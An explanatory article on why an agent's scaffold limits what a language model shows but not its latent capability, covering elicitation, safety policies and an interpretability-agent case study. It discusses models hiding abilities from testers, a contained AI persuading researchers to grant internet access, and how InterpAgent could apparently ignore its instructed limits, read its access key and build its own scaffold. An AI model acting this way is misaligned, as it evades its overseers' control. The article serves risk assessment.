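# Why a scaffold limits what a language-model agent shows but not what its model can do

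## What a scaffold is, and two senses of what a model can do

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its *weights*, often billions of numbers, determine how it responds to any input. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights using a very large body of text, and later using examples of the work they want. After that, the weights change only if someone trains the model again, so asking it a question leaves them as they are. Further training, usually on a small set of examples, is called *fine-tuning*.

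Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a model in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* as a function from a context to an output. The context is everything the model receives in one call: instructions, the question, any documents, and the record of earlier steps. On this description, a model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless something puts it back into the context. The model also can't carry out the commands it writes. If it writes a command to delete a file, the file remains until another program reads the command and runs it.

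The *scaffold* is that other program. It writes the prompts (the instructions and background text that go into the context), provides tools such as a search engine or a command line, keeps the memory, and runs the loop that determines when to call the model again and when to stop. A model running inside a scaffold is an *agent*, and the model alone is the agent's *backbone*. Many authors call the scaffold a "harness." *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls the two words near-synonyms, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, equates them.

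Scaffolds vary widely in size. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is roughly 100 lines of Python, with one tool (a command line), a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Anthropic's Claude Code gives its model 43 tools, and OpenAI's Codex runs to about 1.1 million lines. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code handles safety, the user interface, and ways for other people to add features, and has little to do with finishing tasks.

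A scaffold can provide *affordances*, the resources and opportunities to act that an agent has in its surroundings, such as internet access. It can also impose a *narrow task frame*, a set of instructions, tools and output rules that confines a general-purpose model to one kind of work. Consider a scaffold for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It might show the model some measurements from a network, prompt it for a one-line description of what they have in common, and discard any reply in another form. The same weights could write a play or repair a database, but this agent has no way to do either.

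### One turn of the loop

Most agents today run some version of a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. Barbaste and colleagues found variations on it in all eleven of their systems. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Yao and colleagues gave a Google model, PaLM-540B, three actions on Wikipedia without changing its weights. The model could search for a page and receive the first five sentences, look up a phrase and receive the next sentence containing it, or finish with an answer.

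The researchers wrote worked examples by hand for the model to imitate. One asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The turn begins when the scaffold sends this question to the model. The model replies with a thought in plain English, which is to search for the Colorado orogeny, find where its eastern sector extends, and then find how high that area is. It follows the thought with an action, a search for "Colorado orogeny", and does nothing more until the next turn. The scaffold recognises the action, runs the search, and completes the turn by adding the result to the context. Here the result is a sentence about mountain building in Colorado and surrounding areas.

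The scaffold then calls the model again with the question, thought, action and result so far. Since the result does not mention an eastern sector, the model's next thought is to look that phrase up, and the lookup returns a sentence naming the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" turns up two different regions of that name. A more exact search gives the figure, from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the finish action ends the run.

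Throughout this process, the weights stay the same and only the context grows. A thought has no effect on the outside world, as Yao and colleagues point out; it gets added to the context, and the model reads it on the next call. In a text game about household chores, their best prompt with thoughts succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt without them. It is less clear why the thoughts helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the tasks, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions. On either account, the improvement came from text in the context, with no change to the model.

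Larger scaffolds add roles, such as planner and reviewer. A planner is a call to the model, made before the main work, that breaks the task into steps. Later calls receive these steps along with the task. A reviewer is a call that inspects finished work and either accepts it or sends it back. OpenHands, one of the agents in the Barbaste study, has a type of reviewer: a model judges each finished run, and the scaffold either prompts the agent again or stops. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent with four roles: planner, grounder, reflector and summarizer.

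The different roles in a scaffold are often filled by one set of weights under several prompts. In the system that Pan and colleagues built, the agent starts a new copy of itself and gives the copy only the material for its part of the task. This provides more computation and a fresh context, so a reviewer doesn't have to read through the history that led to a mistake, but it doesn't provide different knowledge. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 programming tasks and found that a majority of the agents failed on 23 of them. In every round, all 30 agents failed on at least one of the same tasks. They tested votes rather than reviews, and used only two models from one company, but a reviewer that shares its author's blind spots seems to face much the same problem.

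### Elicited capability and latent capability

What an agent scores therefore depends on two things, and it helps to write both down. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, use M for the model and H for the scaffold. Give the pair a task x from some collection. It produces a run, τ, the full record of what the model wrote and what the tools returned. A scoring rule r turns the run into a number, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected score is then

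J(M, H) = E[ r(τ, x) ]

where E means the average over tasks, and over repeated runs of each task, since the same agent may go a different way each time.

J(M, H) is the model's *elicited capability*, which is how well it performs with one particular scaffold and budget. H includes the budget. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues allowed each scaffold at most four calls to the model and two searches per question, and a scaffold with forty calls would be a different H. H must exclude the model, although *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* counts the choice of model as part of the scaffold. If H included the model, there would be nothing to hold fixed when the scaffold changes.

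A score always measures a model and its scaffold together. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, states that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't specify how the testers drew those capabilities out.

*Elicitation* is the general word for the drawing out. It covers any method of getting a model to use ability it already has, such as prompting, scaffolding or light fine-tuning. Let S be a stated set of such methods. *Latent capability* is the best performance the same model could reach with any of them:

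L(M, S) = the maximum of J(M, H) over all H in S

J follows Kim and colleagues. Defining latent capability as the maximum is this reference's own formalization, though similar ones exist. Kim and colleagues also write a maximum over H, but they use it as the target of a search for better scaffolds and do not call it a property of the model. The ceiling in the paper by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues is closer to the definition here. It is the highest quality that a system with fixed weights could reach through any scaffold it can construct. They compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools extend what the hands can do without making them more dexterous. They assume that the ceiling exists and say that they have not proved it. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes capability geometrically, with an observed inner region that elicitation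 enlarges and an outer boundary beyond it.

L ranges only over the methods in S, so it needs no assumption about scaffolds that nobody has written. But it changes when S does, so someone has to specify what S contains. One developer's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, lists fine-tuning, prompting, several agents working together, and whatever tools help most, with effort to match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. Fine-tuning is an awkward entry because it changes the weights and so, strictly, the M in J. The tidiest fix is to let an entry in S pair a short training recipe with a scaffold, and to hold fixed the weights that the recipe starts from. People dispute how much training one can allow before it amounts to teaching the model something new, and the notation does not settle this.

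The central inequality follows at once. A maximum is at least as large as every number it ranges over, so for any H in S

J(M, H) ≤ L(M, S)

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model can do and what it shows when tested. *Under-elicitation* means testing a model in a way that leaves this gap large, so that the score understates the model's ability.

Suppose an operator replaces a broad scaffold with a narrow one, both in S. The left side changes, perhaps by a lot, but the right side stays the same because it does not depend on which scaffold is running. The right side can change only if someone changes the weights, the set S, the tasks, or the scoring.

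The scores in this example are invented. The same model tries to repair software bugs with each of the three scaffolds in S.

| Scaffold | Invented score J(M, H) | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone, no tools | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| A coding agent with a command line and the project's tests | 0.65 | 0 |
| An interpretability frame that accepts only one-line answers | 0.05 | 0.60 |

If the operator moves the model from the coding agent to the interpretability frame, its score falls from 0.65 to 0.05 (a few bugs need only one line). The latent capability is still 0.65, because anyone who can put the model back into the coding agent can restore the higher score. If the operator can rule that out for everybody, S should contain only the interpretability frame, and the maximum over S is 0.05.

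The inequality is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. The open questions are how large the gap is in practice and how much of S a tester can search. A wide search is expensive, and testers commonly try only one scaffold or a handful. Their best score is therefore a lower bound on L, except that luck in a finite number of runs can push it higher. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a single ReAct-style scaffold, accordingly presents its results as a conservative lower bound. Such a bound can be far below L. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that one model scored about 33% on a test of software repairs with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. It also observes that the highest-scoring scaffolds usually supply more affordances or more computation.

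### Three reasons for a low score

When J is low, the model may lack the ability, the scaffold may not provide something the model needs, or the model may not be trying.

If the model lacks the ability, every method in S will do badly and the elicitation gap will be small. It is hard to establish that an ability is missing, because the evidence consists of failed attempts to elicit it. As *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) notes, failing to elicit an ability with one prompt does not show that another prompt would also fail.

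Kim and colleagues give an unusually clear example of a scaffold that kept its model from seeing information it could use. Their agent had two rounds of search to answer a question that depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used the second round to search for a restatement of the question. In 128 runs it never retrieved the passage about George Litto, which held the answer, and the agent reported that the text did not mention a producer. A revised scaffold searched for the name found in the first round. It retrieved the passage in 125 of 128 runs, and the agent answered correctly in 122. Kim and colleagues had not changed the model's weights. A tester who used only the first scaffold could easily have concluded that the model was unable to connect two facts.

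Whether a model tries is a matter of *propensity*, which is how likely it is to do something it can do. A model may refuse, give up early, or hold back. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* raises the possibility that strong models could conceal what they can do, but adds that the pretrained models of early 2025 showed no obvious inclination to deceive unprompted. Concealment is a problem for the definition of L if no method in S gets the model to try, because L is then too low and the error can't be detected from the scores. If some method does get the model to try, the shortfall shows up as an elicitation gap, like any other.

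The reasons for an agent's failure are hard to tell apart from the outside. In a sample of their agent's failures on multi-step questions, Yao and colleagues attributed 47% to reasoning errors and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. The scaffold probably caused some of what looked like weak reasoning. When the same model reasoned without any tools, reasoning errors made up only 16% of its failures (it mostly invented facts instead). These are shares of failures, not failure rates, so the comparison is rough, but Yao and colleagues blame the rigid alternation of thought, action and result for part of the difference. They also suspect that the agent repeated itself because of a setting that always takes the most likely next word, which is part of H.

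A further 29% of those failures were right answers that did not match the answer key exactly, which is a fault in r and not evidence about M or H. The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. With exact matching, Kim and colleagues found that a model with 32 billion weights scored below the 8-billion-weight model from the same family, because the larger model tended to reply in full sentences where the key had only a name. With a more lenient scorer, the larger model scored higher.

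METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to turn this sorting into a procedure. METR (2024) advises testers to give the model the best scaffold and tools available, then sort the remaining failures by how likely more elicitation is to fix them. It describes these categories as informed guesses that it had not checked by experiment. METR's *autonomy evals guide* also mentions the opposite risk, that a tester who mistakes real failures for spurious ones will overestimate the model.

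People who accept all of this can still disagree about which side of the inequality to call what a model can do. One view is that the weights set the limit, so a scaffold can reveal or hide ability but cannot add any. Another is that the deployed system sets the limit, since a model acts in the world only through the tools and permissions around it. A third is that latent capability has no definite size until someone says what counts as drawing it out.

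## The case that the weights set the limit

A scaffold can only supply the text that goes into a model's context and determine what happens to the text that comes out. The weights fix everything in between. (A program that edited the model's internal computation while it ran would be more than a scaffold.) People who think the weights set the limit on what a model can do base their case on the scaffold's restricted role.

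Suppose a model writes working code to repair a database when its context contains the right instructions and the database's error messages. This is a fact about the weights, which produce that code at least fairly often when given that context. It remains true after someone moves the model into the interpretability frame, where that context never comes up. Anyone who can supply the old context and use the reply can restore the ability on the next call, without retraining the model.

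A risk assessment has to cover everything that might happen while the weights exist and everyone who might run them. The deployed scaffold is only one of the programs that could surround the model in that time, and it is often the easiest part of the system to replace. The assessment should therefore estimate how well the model would do in the best scaffold that somebody might plausibly put around it. In the earlier notation, this is L(M, S), where S contains the scaffolds within reach of the people and agents who might run the model. The score in the deployed scaffold, J(M, H), covers just one member of S. The word "plausibly" excludes absurd cases, such as a scaffold with the answers already in its prompts.

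### Unchanged weights and changed computation

An instruction still changes the model's computation, because the same weights produce different intermediate results from different inputs. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much these results differ. They studied system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a user's words, in 17 open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights.

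Usama and Chang gave each model 100 questions, without a system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and they compared the model's internal numbers at each layer with and without the prompt. Their measure of similarity, centered kernel alignment, is 1 when the two sets of numbers have the same structure (ignoring rotation and overall scale) and 0 when they have nothing in common. They counted a layer as altered if the average similarity fell below 0.95.

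In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assign a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, altered 50.3% of the layers on average, and prompts that set an output format altered 44.5%. Safety instructions altered only 7.3%, which Usama and Chang could not distinguish statistically from the 4.9% for near-empty prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." An instruction telling the model it had no restrictions produced almost the same pattern across the layers as instructions to avoid harm, with an average correlation of 0.997. The safety prompts still had a detectable effect, since a simple classifier could usually identify the kind of prompt from any layer.

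Usama and Chang conclude that models take in safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and suggest that this explains why users can talk models out of such instructions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by trying to talk models out of the instructions. They also acknowledge that a refusal may need only a small internal change, so the small effect on the layers doesn't show that the instruction is weak.

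The study is of more modest use to the argument from unchanged weights. Every change it reports occurs within a single run. The runs without a prompt used the same weights, and deleting the prompt restores the original computation. But Usama and Chang did not measure ability, and only one of their prompts confined a model to one kind of work (their "domain" prompts assign professions, such as cardiologist or chef). That prompt told the model to act as a Python programmer and write only code, and it altered 54.5% of the layers on average in the smaller models. A narrow task frame is probably more like this prompt and the format prompts than like the safety instructions, so it may reorganise the model's computation quite thoroughly while it is in force. The weights could still set the limit, but this is a reason to doubt that the frame only filters the output of a model that computes just as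 it did before.

### Who can change the scaffold

The most ordinary case is an owner who reuses the model for another job, without intending any harm. The owner only has to edit the prompts and connect some tools, and already has permission to do both. For example, a laboratory that uses a model to describe measurements from neural networks might connect the same model to its code repository a few months later. A working scaffold for that can be as short as the hundred lines of mini-SWE-agent. The laboratory might also reuse the safety assessment from the first job, although the testers measured the model in a different scaffold.

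Rewording a request works only if the user can get text into the context. Unlike the owner, the user can't add tools or raise the budget, and can recover only what the existing output channel can carry. A chatbot can give its user advice that its developer meant to withhold, but it can't act on that advice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, gives the example of a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Prompts that people discover later may still bring out the harmful ability. Rewording is impossible if the scaffold accepts only numerical measurements, unless someone can slip text in among them.

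A thief needs a copy of the weights, the hardware to run them and a scaffold, which can be downloaded for free. The thief then controls every part of H and can also fine-tune the model. If the owner publishes the weights, anyone can do the same without stealing them.

An insider may not need a copy, because staff can often call a model without the restrictions that customers face. For systems that could greatly accelerate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces" and for unauthorised changes to the model. Its recommended controls also apply to the company's chief executive.

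The remaining case is an agent that gains tools while it works. For this to happen, another program must execute the agent's output, and the agent must be able to reach something that widens its access, such as a network connection or a password in a file. An agent with a command line and permission to call its own model could write a second scaffold and run the model in it with new instructions. It would also need the propensity to do this, or a task that leads it to. A coding agent could start on its first turn, but an agent whose scaffold accepts only one-line descriptions could not start unless a bug made the scaffold run a description as a command. Anthropic's policy covers this case less directly than the others. It recommends internal restrictions and code review to limit a model's opportunities for sabotage, but does not discuss an agent that acquires tools partway through a task.

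### The price of improvement after training

So far the argument has mostly concerned ability a model has already shown in some scaffold, but it also applies to scaffolds better than any the model has had. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. These included tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

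Researchers had tested these techniques on different tasks, which made the gains hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. Take a model that someone trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its score with the improvement in place. Then estimate C′, the amount of computation it would take to train a model that reaches the same score without the improvement. The gain is

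CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as five times the training computation would have. In one example, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the model checked them and picked the one most likely to be right. This method scored higher than a model with 175 billion weights and without a checker, which had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. An equal score would have meant a gain of about 26, so the gain is more than 26.

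Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training computation. The cost of running the model often stayed the same, but for some techniques it rose a hundredfold or more. A selection of their estimates:

| Technique | Changes the weights? | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple |
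|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| An agent scaffold, LATS | No | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | 0 | About 80 |
| A checker that picks from 100 answers | Only in the checker | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
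| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Yes | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |

The survey supports a claim about low-compute improvement better than a claim about scaffolds. Only the first three techniques in this selection leave all the weights unchanged, and Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate a gain for another scaffold, tree of thoughts. One of their largest figures, a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions, came from further training. However, without extra training, a small programming model that made a million attempts at each problem beat a larger one that made a thousand and had taken about 100 times as much computation to train.

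How much a scaffold can add depends on the weights, as we would expect if the weights set the limit. Davidson and colleagues observe that prompting for step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more, and that these techniques often start to work only once a model is large enough. A critic could use the LATS results against this view, because GPT-3.5 with that scaffold did better on a programming benchmark than GPT-4 did with a simple prompt. The weights alone did not decide which model came out ahead, but that comparison changes both the scaffold and the model.

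The low cost also lets many more people raise a model's performance after its release. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations could afford. Fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% of the original training, which would be less than $5,000 for a $50 million model. The people who make these improvements may do so in ways that the model's developer did not foresee. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

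These estimates are now mostly of historical interest. They describe models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and developers tend to build successful techniques into their standard models, as they had already done with instruction training by 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single figure. Fitting a trend line to one maths benchmark gave them a gain of 1,200,000, and they say some estimates from this method seem implausibly high. A gain in one field is also weak evidence of gains in others, whereas more training tends to help with many tasks at once.

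### What developers and regulators require

By the end of 2025, much of the industry had accepted the argument in its written policies. METR found that seven of the twelve companies' policies included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. The seven were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's policy, in the version that METR quotes, was especially explicit. Its testers try to approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, using the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. Microsoft's policy addresses this by reassessing models at least every six months for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind, in looser wording, "seeks" to equip a model with appropriate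 scaffolding, so that the tests are more likely to cover the systems people will build with it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art. They must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers. The code's examples of how to do this include changing the scaffold, tools, computing budget and rate limits, as well as fine-tuning and prompting. A company that tested a model only in the scaffold it planned to sell would have trouble meeting this standard.

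An industry paper, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), also describes a type of test that fits the argument. In *bottleneck assessments*, testers look for a specific ability that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work. If the model lacks the ability, the obstacle would remain "even if a model were widely shared". That conclusion holds regardless of who has the weights or which scaffold they use, provided the testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability. The Forum lists proper elicitation among the things that make a result valid.

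Anthropic has since moved away from a fixed rule. Its policy in 2025 required researchers to show that they could not elicit dangerous help from a model, even with the resources of a realistic attacker. They had to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to test models without the safety training that might hide an ability. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, has no such requirement. Anthropic now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a product or stealing the weights. Anthropic itself promises regular risk reports and "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. The sections on risk reports in version 3.4, which Anthropic published in July 2026, still include that promise and add no rule about elicitation.

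Anthropic's policy therefore still covers people who might change the scaffold, but it no longer includes instructions for imitating them in tests. Testers may still try the model in other scaffolds, because it would be hard to make a strong argument about stolen weights without doing so. Outsiders now have to check each risk report to see whether they did.

A written rule does not guarantee that developers follow it, either. Anthropic's (2026) web page about the policy still includes the company's October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting for step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

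### A model that nobody runs elsewhere

Suppose an owner keeps the weights on a secure server and only ever uses them in the interpretability frame. The model might be able to do a great deal in some other scaffold, but it will never run in one, so those abilities will harm nobody. If the owner's assessment assumes the best plausible scaffold, it will overstate the risk, and the owner may take needless precautions or give up a useful research tool.

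Defenders of the argument can accept most of this, because S then contains only the interpretability frame. Developers already reason partly in this way. Under OpenAI's policy, the release of the weights is a reason for testers to fine-tune the model. Meta's policy takes into account how the company plans to release a model and the money and equipment an attacker would need.

But in that case the risk is low because the weights are guarded, and a low score in the scaffold is no evidence that the guarding works. The model would get the same score if anyone could download its weights.

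The owner has to show separately that the safeguards work against everyone who could change the scaffold. Preventing careless reuse might take a technical lock, or a review that no team can skip. The owner also has to control the text that enters the context, to guard against users, and test the security around the weights and internal tools against thieves and insiders. The agent itself might also change the scaffold, so someone has to search its environment for anything that would give it more access. These protections have to work for as long as the weights exist, which is difficult to promise. Anthropic expects its protections against theft and misuse to keep meeting its recommended standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

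## The case that the deployed system sets the limit

Suppose the owner's protections hold, so that the weights stay on the server and nobody changes the scaffold. A model can harm someone only through an effect, such as a deleted file, a payment, or a sentence that somebody reads and acts on, and every effect has to pass through the scaffold. A more capable model would therefore still be bound by the scaffold's limits. An agent can't copy a file to an outside server if its machine has no network connection, and it can't move money without access to an account. If a job takes forty calls to the model and the scaffold stops after four, the agent won't finish it.

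The argument needs no information about the model, which is its main attraction. The argument from the weights held the model fixed and varied the scaffold, whereas here we hold the scaffold fixed and vary the model. H now has to include the machine, its connections and the people who read the output. Let the scoring rule r give 1 to a run that causes some particular harm, say copying a private file to an outside server, and 0 to every other run. J(M, H) is then the probability of that harm, and the worst that any model could do in the scaffold is

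B(H) = the maximum of J(M, H) over all models M

If no route leads out of the machine, B(H) is 0. The owner doesn't have to measure the model's latent capability, and it doesn't matter whether the model held back when somebody else measured it. The bound also still holds when the backbone changes, which is useful because researchers swap backbones freely. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) runs the same interpretability agent on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen-3-Coder.

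### Apollo Research's framework

Apollo Research, an organisation in London that evaluates AI systems, published the distinctions that this argument needs. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, start from an AI system's effects on the world and work backwards through the causes. These are the system's behaviour, its affordances, its capabilities and propensities, and eventually its training and the institutions around it. They define three sets of capabilities:

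- *Absolute capabilities* are the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it can get those affordances from where it is.
- *Contextual capabilities* are the behaviours it could exhibit right now, with its current affordances in its current environment.
- *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual capabilities plus whatever the system could do with affordances that it could eventually make available from its current environment.

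The contextual set therefore lies inside the reachable set, which lies inside the absolute set. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, but that capability is neither contextual nor reachable until someone loads the weights. A system without internet access may have the absolute capability to browse the web but not the contextual one. Sharkey and colleagues' example of a reachable capability is adding two six-digit numbers, which GPT-4 may be unable to do unaided but could do by using a web browser to find a calculator. The boundary is somewhat loose here, since the browser arguably already puts the calculator among the system's current affordances.

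The definition of absolute capabilities fits the view that the weights set the limit. Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent, so a new tool expands a system's contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute capabilities. They want evaluators to test a system with affordances it doesn't yet have. They also expect the independence to weaken as systems become more capable. A very capable system is a more attractive target for thieves and may be better at copying itself elsewhere, so it is more likely to gain affordances its owner never intended.

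The other two definitions support the view that the deployed system sets the limit. A behaviour outside the reachable set won't happen, even if the same weights could produce it in another system, and the owner can shrink that set without retraining the model.

The gap between contextual and reachable capabilities is a problem for this view. In one of the framework's examples, a dangerous system has no access to the outside world except a terminal through which it talks to researchers. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it is persuasive enough, it might talk the researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities could be dangerously large. The researchers are part of H, so B(H) is above 0 even though the machine has no internet connection. The owner could reply that this particular model isn't persuasive enough, but that is a claim about the model's ability,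 which the argument was supposed to do without.

The framework also doesn't correspond exactly to the distinction between weights and scaffold. By "AI system" Sharkey and colleagues mean the model together with its standing prompts and any database it retrieves text from. A new prompt can therefore change a system's absolute capabilities while the weights stay constant. In their example, a model can't carry out cyberattacks until its prompt includes the documentation for attack software. Latent capability, by contrast, stays the same when the owner switches between prompts in S. A scaffold affects both the system's affordances, through its program, and its capabilities, through its prompts.

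One of the framework's main recommendations is to audit any decision to expand a system's affordances. The audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. It would apply to releasing the system to more people, giving it new tools, interfaces or scaffolds, changing its guardrails, and letting it interact with the world during training. Sharkey and colleagues also want a renewed audit when the prompts or the retrieval database change. The laboratory in the previous section would need an audit for connecting its interpretability model to a code repository. These audits would be expensive for a company that often adds tools to its agents, but Sharkey and colleagues deliberately put safety ahead of cost and political viability.

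### An agent that studies another model

An interpretability agent is a useful test case because its job sounds narrow. Researchers often study a language model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features match things people recognise, such as French text or Python code, and somebody has to work out which ones do.

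InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automates this work. A supervisor passes the user's requests to two sub-agents. FeatureFinder runs groups of prompts through the model under study, usually one of Google's Gemma-2 models, and looks for features that are more active on one group than on the rest. FeatureExplainer proposes an explanation for a feature, writes 12 texts that should activate it and 12 that should not, measures the activations, and revises the explanation to account for the failures. For one feature with an automatic label about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, the revised explanations identified informal French, which the label had missed.

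Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used three general-purpose models as backbones for InterpAgent: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Whatever makes InterpAgent narrow must therefore come from the scaffold.

The same was true of an earlier agent, MAIA, which studies models that process images. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built it on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). The system prompt describes a small Python library with functions that find the images a neuron responds to most, generate or edit other images, and log the results. The model writes a Python function that combines these tools, and the scaffold runs it. A separate user prompt sets the task and the form of the answer, which is a description of the neuron followed by a short label. The researchers used other user prompts to have MAIA look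 for biases in an image classifier and for features a classifier should not rely on.

MAIA's user prompt also contains an instruction to write one function per experiment and nothing else. Its successor, SAIA, does interpretability too but has a looser interface. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), SAIA can write several free-form blocks of code per experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones. The researchers also added support for newer models, particularly Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

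InterpAgent's restrictions, as its published design and prompts describe them, are as follows.

| Restriction | In InterpAgent | Enforced by software, or left to the model? | What it would block if it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions not to invent tasks, add steps or modify code | Left to the model | Any work outside the requested analysis |
| Tool list | A few interpretability tools, plus one that runs Python code | Software, but the Python tool opens up most of what the machine allows | Actions that no listed tool can perform |
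| Data access | Folders of prompts and results, which the user names | Left to the model | Reading or changing other files |
| Network | Fetches examples from Neuronpedia, an online collection of features | The design includes no restriction | Sending data out or downloading new tools |
| Credentials | The tools take the backbone's access key from the environment | The design includes no restriction | Calling the backbone for other purposes |
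| Budget | By default, 3 rounds of revision and 24 test texts per feature | Software counts the rounds, but the model can choose the number | Long or expensive projects |
| Output format | A structured file with the explanation, confidence and test results | Software writes this file, but Python code can write others | Any other kind of output |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando may have run the agent on a locked-down machine, but they do not describe one. They were building a research prototype and had no particular reason to guard against it.

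The tool list, apparently the firmest restriction, limits the supervisor much more than the sub-agents. The supervisor's prompt lists tools for calling the sub-agents but none for running code. Each sub-agent, however, has a Python tool. The specialised tools return Python code as text, which the model must then pass to the Python tool to run. FeatureExplainer's prompt includes the rule "Never modify code unless instructed", but the described design includes no check that the model passes the code on unchanged. If the model changed a line or wrote a different program altogether, the Python tool would presumably run it.

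The access key matters for a similar reason. FeatureExplainer's code needs the key to call a language model, which writes test texts and criticises explanations. The key is in the environment where the Python tool also runs, so other code there could probably read it and call the backbone with new instructions. That code would be the kind of second scaffold described in the previous section, which an agent writes for itself, and this agent already has everything it needs to write one.

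The explanation tool only partly enforces its budget. Once it starts, its own code ends the loop after a maximum number of rounds, but the model sets that maximum when it calls the tool and can call the tool again afterwards. A spending cap on the access key would be harder to get around. With GPT-4o mini, a typical feature took 13 model calls and cost about $0.006, so an owner could set the cap very low without hindering the work.

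*AnyBottle* (2026) gives another example of mixed limits in its version of MAIA for models that run locally. The prompt includes a rule against importing, overwriting or reassigning the objects that give the agent its tools. Software counts the rounds and, after 25, sends the agent an instruction to conclude. That limit is firm only if the scaffold also stops calling a model that keeps experimenting.

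### Enforced and instructed limits

"Narrow", then, covers two kinds of limit. An *enforced limit* is one that software outside the model applies, such as a missing network connection or a loop that stops after a set number of calls. An *instructed limit* is a sentence in the context that works only if the model follows it.

B(H) takes the maximum over all models, so only an enforced limit, which holds regardless of what a model tends to do, can lower it. Removing the network connection can bring B(H) down to 0 for harms that need one. If the owner leaves the connection in place and adds a sentence forbidding its use, J(M, H) may fall a long way for an obedient model, but B(H) doesn't change, because some possible model would ignore the sentence. Instructed limits may still work well with a particular model, but finding that out takes experiments on that model.

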